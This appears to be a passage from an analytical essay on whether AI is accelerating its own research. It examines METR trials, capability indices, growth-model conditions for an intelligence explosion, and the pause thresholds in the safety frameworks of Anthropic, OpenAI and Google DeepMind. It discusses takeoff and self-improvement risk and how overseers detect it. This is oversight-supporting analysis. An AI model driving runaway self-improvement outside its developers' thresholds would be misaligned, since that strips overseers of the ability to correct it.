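Both later results are compatible with AI having had no effect, but people posted online that METR had found an 18% productivity boost. *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026) corrects this misreading. METR considers the data from the later trial unreliable.

The main problem was that developers had come to depend on AI. Some refused to take part if it meant working without it, and many participants held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Suppose developers held back a quarter of their tasks, and AI halved the time those took but saved only 4% on the rest. If all tasks took equally long without AI, the measured saving would be 4%, but the true average would be about 16%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed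 who was willing to join.

METR concludes that AI probably sped up open-source developers by late 2025, but it cannot tell by how much. Even a reliable result would have measured the speedup in open-source programming, not the pace of AI research.

### Felt and measured gains

In May 2026, METR published a survey with separate questions about how much faster people work with AI and how much more value they produce, since the two can differ. METR calls surveys a flawed but useful complement to other evidence. The worst flaw is that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

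In METR's early 2025 trial, developers thought they worked about 1.25 times as fast with AI but actually worked 0.84 times as fast, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's research staff overstated their fourfold gain by the same factor, the true gain was about 2.7 times. This adjustment is crude because Anthropic asked about output rather than time, its staff had much better models, and nobody knows whether a year of heavy use makes people better judges of AI's help.

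What these gains imply for the pace of progress depends on the disputed conversions from the previous section. Anthropic's figure was that progress would double at an uplift of about 40, while Kwa estimated that algorithmic progress would double at 3.5. If progress is uplift raised to some fixed power, the results are:

| Uplift | Pace of progress, Anthropic's conversion | Pace of algorithmic progress, Kwa's conversion |
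| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.7 (corrected) | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 4 (as reported) | 1.3 | 2.2 |

If progress had become twice as fast, new models should eventually show it.

### Trends in capability indices

A capability index combines scores on many tests into one number, so that people can compare models released years apart. Epoch AI's index draws on 40 benchmarks. Wiblin says in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a July 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that the index rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 until September 2024, when it began to rise two to three times as fast, and that it was still rising at the faster rate in mid-2026. Other ways of analysing the data show a smaller acceleration.

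METR measures the length of coding tasks that AI can complete half of the time, and its results show a similar change. That length doubled about every seven months until mid-2024 and about every four months afterwards, or 1.75 times as fast. By July 2026, METR's tasks were too easy to measure the best models, so the results could no longer show whether progress was still accelerating.

The timing makes it unlikely that AI's own research caused the change. The change coincided with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code was still in the low single digits five months later, when Claude Code launched. More likely, people found a better way to train models. AI may have helped sustain the faster pace since then, but the index can't separate its help from the continuing benefits of the new method.

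Short stretches of the index can also be very misleading. Epoch AI gives these scores for leading models without reasoning:

| Model | Date | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | 132.7 |

The best score rose by 0.3 points in almost a year and then by 6.2 points in under seven months. Someone who compared only those two periods would have concluded that progress had become about 30 times as fast, at a time when AI was doing very little AI research. The scores are also so uncertain that Epoch AI's range for GPT-4, 120.8 to 130.1, is wider than the entire rise in the table.

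### Anthropic's jump in spring 2026

Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch AI's index and published it in the system card (the technical and safety report) for Mythos Preview. Claude models had improved steadily for two years. With Mythos Preview, they made about six months' worth of progress in three months, which could have been the first sign that AI was speeding up its own development.

The next result weakened that interpretation. Anthropic kept improving the model for two months and released the successor as Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Progress in that period returned to roughly its old rate, even though staff had been using Mythos heavily in their research.

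Wiblin thinks Mythos's size could explain the jump. Mythos was reportedly about five times as large as the earlier Opus models, and larger models perform better. If Anthropic trained a model of that size sooner than past trends predicted, the model's scores would have jumped even without AI's help with the research. Similar jumps should then follow every year or two, whenever a company has enough chips to train a new largest model. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic, which is evidence against Wiblin's explanation if the estimate refers to the same jump.

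Two months of data is not enough to settle this. Suppose an index normally rises 10 points a year, and individual models typically score 2 points above or below the trend.

| Pace of progress | Extra points after two months | Extra points after a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 times the old pace | 0.5 | 3 |
| 2 times the old pace | 1.7 | 10 |

After two months, even a doubling of the pace would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Ideas researchers found with Mythos's help also had very little time to reach its successor. The return to trend is therefore good evidence that Mythos did not immediately set off runaway progress, but weak evidence about whether it made research 1.3 times or twice as fast.

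Tests of what AI can discover alone give some reason to credit people and chips with most of the recent gains. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The paper's technique has a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved at most 15% of that technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. The test covered only one technique, and Owen and Bye describe the results as early.

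Anthropic tested judgement about research directions more directly. Mythos suggested a better direction in 64% of cases where Anthropic's researchers thought they had gone in the wrong one, but in only 20% of cases where they thought they had chosen well. Wiblin notes that beating people is easier on their own admitted mistakes, and that AI models judged which direction was better, although they could see how each had turned out.

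Some research tasks are much easier to hand over to AI than others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of multi-hour research tasks without human help, and did far better at checking training runs than at complex coding. But a success rate does not measure how much sooner the next model will arrive, and tests of agents working alone leave out the help AI gives people.

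### Google DeepMind's October 2026 findings

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the most direct answer from a developer. It states in one heading that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and in the next that some components are "getting automated, but humans remain involved". "End-to-end" refers to the whole process of producing a better model, so faster coding alone would not count.

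Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment rather than to help from AI.

AI was meanwhile doing much more of the coding. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) gives these figures from the safety report:

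- AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code.
- The share of code changes that were mostly AI's work rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September.
- About 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions, which leaves about 12% for autonomous agents.

A trigger set at AI writing 75% of code would have fired at a company that found no significant acceleration in its research. A trigger set at AI making half of all code changes would have fired only if it counted every change that was mostly AI's work, because autonomous agents made too few changes to reach half on their own.

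However, the rise in AI's share of coding is too recent for the index to reflect all of it. Google had already given selected users access to Argon by September 30, so most of the work on it must have happened before AI's share reached 91%. If the extra coding help speeds up research, later models should show more of the effect.

Outside tests confirm that Argon was a large step for Google, but the size of the step depends on the comparison. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, gives the model 53 on the company's own index. That is 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous model above its cheaper Flash class, but only 12 points above Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google had not released a proprietary model above the Flash class for more than seven months, so Argon could include improvements built up over that time. Argon also only matched OpenAI's GPT-6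 Astra, and a company that is catching up may improve quickly by adopting methods its rivals have already shown to work.

### Does its chief's statement contradict the report?

In a Financial Times interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had become head of Google DeepMind in August, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent capability gains and faster releases. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18.

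He was using the term loosely, which is why this sounds like the opposite of what the company had reported a month earlier. The News International explains the term as AI helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve its successors. On the company's podcast ten days before, Kavukcuoglu had said that agents already controlled some of the computing power for developing future Gemini models and were running experiments with it, but that a full cycle without people was still far off. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) notes that Google has not disclosed how much computing power the agents control, or how much of the recent gains came from automating research.

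Both accounts could be true. AI may have done much useful work on Argon without speeding up progress, if the same progress now takes more work. Frequent releases are also a poor measure of research speed, because a company can release one set of advances as four models of different sizes and prices. The newer models may also have benefited from AI more than Argon did, since the report came out before three of them.

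Their explanations of Argon are harder to reconcile. In the safety report, the company credits more computing power and organisational investment, while in the interview it gives AI a major role in the capability gains of a period that includes Argon's release. Computing power could explain why Argon rose above the trend while AI helped to maintain the trend itself, but the company doesn't say so in either place. It had reason to show in a safety report that a danger had not yet arrived, and to show in a newspaper interview that it was ahead.

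The report is better evidence than the interview for deciding whether to pause, because it addresses acceleration directly and refers to a measured trend. The interview gives no number to compare with a threshold. Google could largely resolve the disagreement by publishing its index scores for all four models and the computing power it used to develop each one.

### What a steady trend can rule out

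An index measures only actual progress, which is one of the two quantities the progress multiplier compares. Suppose the example laboratory adopts AI while also hiring more people and buying more chips, and its index keeps rising by 10 points a year.

| What would have happened without AI | Points a year without AI | Progress multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth in staff and chips outpaces the rising difficulty of research | 12 | 0.8 |
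| Growth in staff and chips exactly offsets it | 10 | 1 |
| Rising difficulty slows progress somewhat | 6.25 | 1.6 |
| Rising difficulty slows progress severely | 2 | 5 |

In the first row, AI has made research slower, perhaps because people spend too long correcting its work. The third row matches the multiplier of 1.6 in the previous section. All four laboratories would report the same steady trend.

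The last row is the least plausible. If AI sped up progress fivefold and the trend stayed steady, people's unaided progress must have fallen by 80%, even though there were more researchers and more chips than before. Research probably doesn't become that much harder in a year or two. A steady trend is therefore strong evidence against a multiplier of 5, but it does little to show whether the multiplier is 1 or 1.6.

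Wiblin describes an AI researcher who said that some work that took a year during a PhD a decade ago would now take an afternoon, partly because of shared code libraries. Yet Wiblin thinks these huge savings did little more than keep the pace of progress roughly constant. Anthropic's research team has also grown from tens of people to thousands without a radical speedup. AI agents may be another improvement that researchers need just to maintain the pace, although one anecdote about some tasks can't show how much slower progress would have been without the libraries.

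Because of the lag described in the previous section, a steady trend is also weak evidence of what will happen next. The first model that could make progress self-accelerating would still fall on the existing trend line.

A rising trend would be just as hard to interpret if spending were growing faster too. Effective compute, the measure behind Davidson's takeoff estimates, combines computing power and better algorithms by design. METR gives the example of a model trained with twice the computing power of an earlier one, using algorithms that need half as much for the same performance. Effective compute has then grown fourfold, but only the better algorithms could reflect AI's help with research, and people may have found those without AI.

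In a 2025 survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute defined a dramatic acceleration as effective compute growing by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Eight experts on AI forecasting gave this a median probability of 20%, and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of prediction, gave it 8%. When they imagined AI outperforming human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the experts' median was 20.5% and the superforecasters' was 18%. These forecasts predate the 2026 evidence, and METR called its small survey only suggestive. An acceleration on that scale could also come partly from a surge in spending, though both groups thought computing power itself was unlikely to start growing significantly faster.

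METR also noted that maintaining the pace of 2025 already required growth in investment that may be unsustainable. A more revealing test would therefore be whether a company's index kept rising at the old rate for several years after its spending on staff and chips stopped growing. If it did, something else would have to be making up the difference, and AI would be the obvious candidate. Spending is unlikely to stop growing soon at Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026.

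## Which measure comes closest to self-acceleration

As long as companies keep adding staff and chips, a capability index cannot show whether AI could keep progress accelerating without those additions. Another approach is to work out what would have to happen inside a laboratory for AI to do this, then find the measure that comes closest to capturing it.

### The condition

Economists often describe research with an equation from Charles Jones's 1995 model of growth, which Ord and others adapt to AI:

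growth rate of A = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

A is the laboratory's software capability, or how much its models can do with a fixed amount of computing power. R is research input, the combined effort of people and AI, and c is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 0.8, doubling research input makes progress only 1.7 times as fast. The exponent β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find.

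Suppose the software becomes 1% more capable and the laboratory therefore has 1% more AI labour, with the same people and chips as before.

1. The next improvements are harder to find, which lowers the growth rate by β%.
2. The extra AI labour raises research input by ε%, where ε is the output elasticity of AI labour.
3. The extra research input raises the growth rate by λε%.

Growth therefore accelerates only if λε is greater than β, or

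ε > β/λ = 1/r

Here r = λ/β is the returns to research, the number of times software capability doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, r is 1.6 and the elasticity must exceed 62.5% for growth to accelerate. Each 1% gain in capability would lower the growth rate by 0.1% if the elasticity were 50%, and raise it by 0.1% if the elasticity were 75%.

If AI does all the research, 1% more AI labour means 1% more research input, so the elasticity is 100% and the condition becomes r > 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* uses this version of the condition.

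The example laboratory is far from meeting the condition. With a fixed staff, its elasticity is zero, because choosing and judging are the bottleneck. If it can spend the savings from cheaper AI on hiring people, the elasticity equals AI's share of spending, 7.4%. At that elasticity, extra AI labour would make progress accelerate only if r were above 13, even though AI does 80% of the old tasks.

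### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input, over a period when both were fairly steady. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, puts these growth rates at 0.92 and 0.86 a year on a logarithmic scale, where 0.69 is a doubling. That gives an r of 1.07.

The table compares this with other published estimates. Those for language models and computer vision come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). The broad range for several kinds of software comes from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

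| Basis of the estimate | Central r | Range | Elasticity needed at the central r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 53% |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 79% |
| Mainly the cost of running language models (October 2026) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 93% |
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Over 100%, so full automation would not be enough |
| Several kinds of software | None given | 1–4 | 25–100% across the range |

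*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026) uses a value of about 1, assuming that software efficiency and research input both triple each year.

Software efficiency is hard to measure. According to Forethought, the efficiency of training image-recognition systems doubled about every 16 months, while for systems that play the video game Dota it doubled every 25 days. Even the figures from the four sources behind the 1.07 estimate range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year. Dividing each by the same growth in staff would give an r from 0.1 to 1.4.

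The lowest figure comes from a study that retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. It accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only a 2.6-fold gain was independent of the size of the training run. If most software advances help only in ever larger runs, r would be much lower in a laboratory whose computing power had stopped growing. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that some earlier analyses ignored this dependence on scale, but it also finds that some of them underestimated how fast software was improving, which would make r higher.

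Research input is no easier to measure. Ho and Whitfill measured it by counting the people who wrote papers in each field. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that defining a field too narrowly or too broadly could bias r in either direction.

Counting chips as an input makes a bigger difference. In one of Ho and Whitfill's calculations, computing power has an exponent of about two-thirds, which leaves one-third for labour. Even if AI did all the labour, its elasticity would be only 33%, so progress would accelerate only if r were above 3. Their figures for software, staff and chips give an r of about 0.95.

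Even a reliable value of r would not show how fast progress would accelerate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* averages Ho and Whitfill's estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. If AI did all the research and nothing else limited it, each doubling of capability would take 76% as long as the last, and progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. But a λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, whereas most models assume that it less than doubles the pace because some of their work overlaps. Halving both λ and β would leave r unchanged but lengthen the 17 months to about 32.

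### Newly automated tasks

So far, AI has only been doing more of the same tasks. Better software can also take over tasks that people still do, which raises the ceiling on the speedup. If the example laboratory's task share rises from 80% to 81%, the ceiling rises from 5 to 5.3. If it rises from 95% to 96%, the ceiling rises from 20 to 25. The second step raises the ceiling more because it removes a fifth of the remaining human work, while the first removes a twentieth.

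Acceleration therefore depends on how quickly the work that only people can do shrinks. If the example laboratory has plenty of AI labour, halving that work doubles its output. Its progress then accelerates if each 1% gain in capability removes more than (1/r)% of the remaining human work. If r is 1.6, each doubling of capability has to remove more than 35% of the remaining human work. Starting from 80%, AI's task share would have to pass 87% after one doubling, 92% after two and 94.5% after three. The laboratory could meet this condition while the elasticity of AI labour was still zero.

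*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* derives a more general version, in which lasting acceleration requires AI both to get cheaper to run and to learn new tasks. If AI only gets cheaper to run, the tasks that people still do eventually limit progress, and if it only learns new tasks, the laboratory has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more work. The slower of the two improvements determines the long-run pace.

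The paper estimates the second channel from METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. It assumes that AI can do every research task up to a certain length and no longer ones. On its baseline figures, each doubling of that length automates 60% of the remaining human hours. That is 3.45 times the rate needed for acceleration, while the efficiency channel is only just above its required rate, at 1.07 times. Both channels exceed their required rates in 49% of simulations with varied inputs. According to the paper, this percentage is not the probability of an intelligence explosion.

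The 60% figure is fragile because it comes from only 15 tasks, all longer than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. Fitting the same data from one hour upwards gives 30%. Length is also a poor guide to how well AI will do a task. Choosing a research question, for example, may take an afternoon, but it is one of the things AI does worst.

Anthropic's records allow a rough check. The company sorted its research and development into 378 task categories and weighted them by staff time. AI did 1% of this work with only high-level supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August, so the share still needing more human involvement fell by a quarter, from 99% to 74%. If software capability doubled every 4.5 months, an estimate that *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites for AI in general, each 1% gain in capability reduced that share by about 0.38%. The table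 shows how the result depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and on how much of the change came from better software rather than more computing power. At an r of 1.6, the figure has to exceed 0.625%.

| Share of the change due to software | Rise in the ceiling per 1% gain in capability, σ = 0 | The same, σ = 0.61 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All of it | 0.38% | 0.97% |
| 46%, the baseline for task length in *Efficiency vs Capability* | 0.17% | 0.45% |

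Only one of the four results passes. The calculation is crude, partly because the remainder includes work that AI does under closer direction. But it suggests that a company could estimate this channel from records it already keeps, if someone could also measure σ for research tasks. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, no such estimate exists.

### The productivity gain from each new model

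Measuring how much more productive researchers become with a better model would capture both channels, because it includes help with old tasks and with new ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that making software 1% more efficient adds about 0.065 points to Epoch AI's capability index. With an r of 1, each extra point has to raise research productivity by at least 15% for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the upgrade would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

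The paper estimates a real gain of about 9% per point by spreading the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. A gain of roughly tenfold would have met the condition. The 9% is probably too high, since the corrected 2.7-fold gain from the previous section would give only 6%. Staff were also surveyed about Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8, so the reported gain and the 16 points are for different models.

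However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If productivity had doubled over the last four points alone, each of those points would have raised it by 19%. The paper says the gain per point is probably increasing and does not rule out self-acceleration in the near future.

### How the measures compare

The ranking below is an inference from the growth equation and the example laboratory, not a published result. Suppose AI gradually takes over the choosing and judging too, while the laboratory keeps its 100 people and can buy as much AI labour as it needs at $20,000 per person-year. The last column uses the earlier assumptions that labour and computing power matter equally and that half of progress comes from larger training runs.

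| Task share, frozen list | Hour share by running time | Spending share | Research output | Overall progress multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 29% | 7.4% | 5 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 47% | 15% | 10 | 2.1 |
| 95% | 66% | 28% | 20 | 2.7 |
| 99% | 91% | 66% | 100 | 5.5 |

AI's share of spending passes 62.5% only when AI does 98.8% of the old tasks, and by then research output is 84 times its original level. If AI became cheaper along the way, the share would pass 62.5% even later. The share jumps to 100% when AI takes over the last task.

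| Measure | Closeness to the condition | Lead time | As AI takes over the last tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task share, frozen list | Indirect: the shrinking of the human remainder matters more than the level | Long, with frequent false alarms | Rises by a few points while the ceiling multiplies |
| Task share, only tasks people still do | None | None | Stays near zero until people have nothing left to do |
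| Hour share and share of code | Weak | Long, but it varies with the method of counting | Flattens out near 100% |
| Spending share | Equals the elasticity if the laboratory buys the cheapest mix; misses new tasks | Probably short | Can jump to 100% |
| Capital share | Weak, because experiments and training dominate it | Unclear | Barely moves |
| Contribution share, output lost without AI | Weak, because it reflects past help | Long | Flattens out near 100% |
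| Contribution share, effect of a little more AI | Is the elasticity itself; misses new tasks | Probably short | Can jump from 0% to 100% |
| Progress multiplier | Shows the result, if one follows its trend | None, or negative | Rises after a delay |

In theory, spending share comes closest among the measures a company could calculate from its accounts. The effect of adding a little more AI labour comes closer still, but measuring it would require an experiment, such as giving extra AI labour to randomly chosen teams. Neither measure captures newly automated tasks, which could accelerate progress while both measures are still low.

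AI's share of the tasks on a frozen list gives the earliest warning, but it can easily give a false one, as the history of chip design shows. The measure is more informative if a regulator tracks the share humans still do instead of waiting for AI to reach a fixed percentage. A fall in the human share from 10% to 5% matters as much as a fall from 20% to 10%, because each halves the remaining human work.

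The multiplier can confirm that progress has sped up, but often too late. METR's forecasting survey, for example, defined an acceleration over a two-year period. By the end of those two years, six years' worth of growth at the old pace would already have happened.

No measure gives much warning if AI acquires the missing skills all at once. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated a 15% chance that the first AI able to do all the coding would also be able, or very nearly able, to do all the research. Otherwise, they thought people working without AI's help would typically need about four years to develop the missing skills.

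### What the ranking assumes

The condition assumes that AI labour grows in proportion to software capability, which is natural if better software only lets a laboratory run more copies of the same model. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, because a laboratory could also make its models more intelligent. The figures in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* imply that 1% better software is equivalent to between 1% and 2% more AI labour. At 2%, the elasticity needed at an r of 1.6 falls from 62.5% to about 32%. The example laboratory's spending share would still not reach that level until AI did 96% of the old tasks, so the measure remains a late one.

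Experiments could change the ranking more. Spending share leaves out the chips used to run experiments, which cost the example laboratory $300 million a year. Including them lowers AI labour's share of costs from 7.4% to 2%. If AI then did all the work at the same level of output, its share would rise to 100% with chips excluded, but only to about 3% with chips included. If experiments are the bottleneck, the 100% figure would be a false alarm. The estimates in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* vary too widely to show whether they are.

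AI's share of OpenAI's spending on research labour was at least 19% in August 2026, if a researcher costs $1 million a year. With researchers' use of agents doubling every month, that share would have passed 62.5% in November. But if OpenAI had 2,000 researchers and the rest of its research budget stayed at the 2025 level of $19 billion, AI labour would then have been only about 15% of total research spending. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but without the starting share this can't be compared with either threshold.

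A laboratory could also meet the condition only briefly, during one of the growth spurts described in the section on Amdahl's law. A temporary acceleration could still be very large. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a case in which labour and computing power are complements with a σ of about 0.83, and unlimited AI labour could make software progress up to about 30 times as fast.

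Finally, the equation may be wrong. In its usual form, any lasting acceleration makes capability infinite by a fixed date. Ord shows that this result depends on the equation's exact form. If capability grew at a rate proportional to A × log(A), for example, its percentage growth rate would keep rising, but capability would never become infinite. Meeting the condition therefore means that progress is accelerating at that moment, but it is little evidence of where progress will end.

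## What existing pause and safety thresholds measure

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published thresholds for AI's role in their own research. Most refer to the pace of progress or to what a model could do. None of the thresholds below is defined as a share of the work done by AI, unless one counts those that require AI to be able to do all of it.

### Anthropic: two years of progress in one

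Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, has two tests for automated AI research, and meeting either one meets the threshold. The first is whether Anthropic's models could "fully substitute" for all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is whether AI progress shows a "dramatic acceleration" that probably comes from automating research.

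The acceleration test requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant AI help. The pace must also be double the fastest Anthropic has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. If progress doubled, two years of these gains would occur in one, for an 81-fold increase. A company could also reach 81-fold by using 27 times the computing power while algorithms improved threefold as usual, but this would not count, because the extra progress would come from chips.

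In February 2026, Anthropic's test was whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant doubling the pace of progress in capabilities. On the assumptions used earlier for the example laboratory's multiplier, doubling researchers' productivity makes overall progress only 1.2 times as fast.

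In July Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not met if progress holds steady but would have been far slower without AI. A laboratory with a steady trend and a progress multiplier of 5 would therefore not cross it. Anthropic reasons that the trend may continue if other factors keep cancelling out AI's help. That makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway progress, but Anthropic would then need a forecast to identify the first model able to cause it.

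Crossing the threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to pause. The company plans to pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, assess its models' behaviour systematically, and publish risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. It commits to delaying development only if it has a clear lead over every competitor and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all competitors with comparable models have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. It would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. The original 2023 policy was stricter, committing Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

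### Anthropic's decision in November 2026

In February, Anthropic was still using an older threshold, which AI would meet if it could automate the work of the company's entry-level researchers. Anthropic's models had become too capable for most of the relevant tests, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

By August, Anthropic put the acceleration in AI progress at less than the threshold factor of 2, but SiliconANGLE reported that the company was less confident of this than before. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the unredacted report. No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish that from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that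 Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers a longer period than the two months after Mythos Preview, when progress seemed to return to its old rate. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the increase. As Lorica notes, the estimate drops to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. A threshold of 2 lies well inside that range.

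On November 10, Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

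Speedups are late warnings, and letting the company act on what it expects reduces the delay. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the same filing that it had once failed to recognise a significant acceleration until after it happened. But the decision now depends on forecasts that outsiders cannot see.

### OpenAI: a generation in a fifth of the time

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, covers self-improvement alongside biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. A model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. OpenAI must then protect the model with stronger security. This threshold measures how much a model helps researchers, which could increase a lot before overall progress did.

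OpenAI's "Critical" level requires either a superhuman research-scientist agent or a "generational model improvement" in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the step from its o1 model to o3, which would take four weeks at that pace. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. This is the closest of the three companies' duties to a pause trigger.

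*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the threshold is too permissive and that OpenAI defines neither a generational improvement nor "several months". It proposes instead that development halt when AI can complete half of the tasks that take a person two months, as measured by METR's method and judged by an independent body. That rule is clearer, but METR's tasks were already too easy for the best models by July 2026, so someone would first have to build much longer ones. The rule also measures what AI can do rather than how fast research is moving, so it could trigger a halt at a company where a shortage of chips kept research slow.

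### Google DeepMind: acceleration or a whole team's work

In September 2025, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework had two levels for AI research. A model reached the acceleration level once its use had made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reached the automation level if it could do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same cost. Google DeepMind (2025) committed to reviewing its safety case, a detailed argument that it has made the risks manageable, before deploying such models on a large scale, even internally.

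"Substantially" has no number attached, so when Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it saw no significant acceleration, nobody could check the finding against a published figure. Version 3.1 of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which took effect in April 2026, added a new kind of level, the "tracked capability level", in certain areas. It also combined the section on AI research with the one on misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend). The assessment *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new levels but criticises the company for still relying on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

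### Plans to slow down without a threshold

Proposals for a wider slowdown can leave the trigger to political judgment. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommended a course of events in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a joint regulatory regime with China as the plan's core. In the scenario, a series of alarming advances convinces American officials that events are out of control, and no particular measurement of AI research triggers the agreement.

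In November the AI Futures Project followed this with a proposal to pace AI by reallocating computing power, and another for verified disclosures of how companies allocate it. These would track how companies use their chips, which is closer to measuring spending than measuring speedup.

The "Pacing the Frontier" petition, quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, also does not specify when anyone should use the tools it requests.

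### The share that each speedup implies

The example laboratory gives a rough way to compare these thresholds with a share. Assume again that labour and computing power matter equally and that half of progress comes from larger training runs. Then

overall multiplier = 0.5 × √(research output) + 0.5

A multiplier of 2 requires research output to be 9 times its old level, which means people can do only a ninth of the old mix of work and AI's task share is 89%. A multiplier of 5 requires 81 times the old output, which puts AI's task share at 98.8%.

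| Threshold | What it counts | Task share at which the example laboratory would reach it | Company's duty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, acceleration | Pace of progress, doubled | 89% | Security, logging and outside review |
| Anthropic, substitution | What AI could do | 100% | The same |
| OpenAI, High | Help to each researcher | No clear equivalent | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical (pace) | Time per generation, cut to a fifth | 98.8% | Halt until it specifies safeguards |
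| OpenAI, Critical (agent) | What AI could do | 100% | The same |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration (2025) | Pace of progress, no number | Unclear | Safety review |
| Google DeepMind, automation (2025) | What AI could do | 100% of one team's work | Safety review |

By this reckoning, OpenAI's threshold for pace would fire when people were doing barely more than 1% of the old work.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a similar conversion and finds that doubling overall progress takes a labour uplift of four to nine. She raises the estimate to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about twelve, and concludes that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

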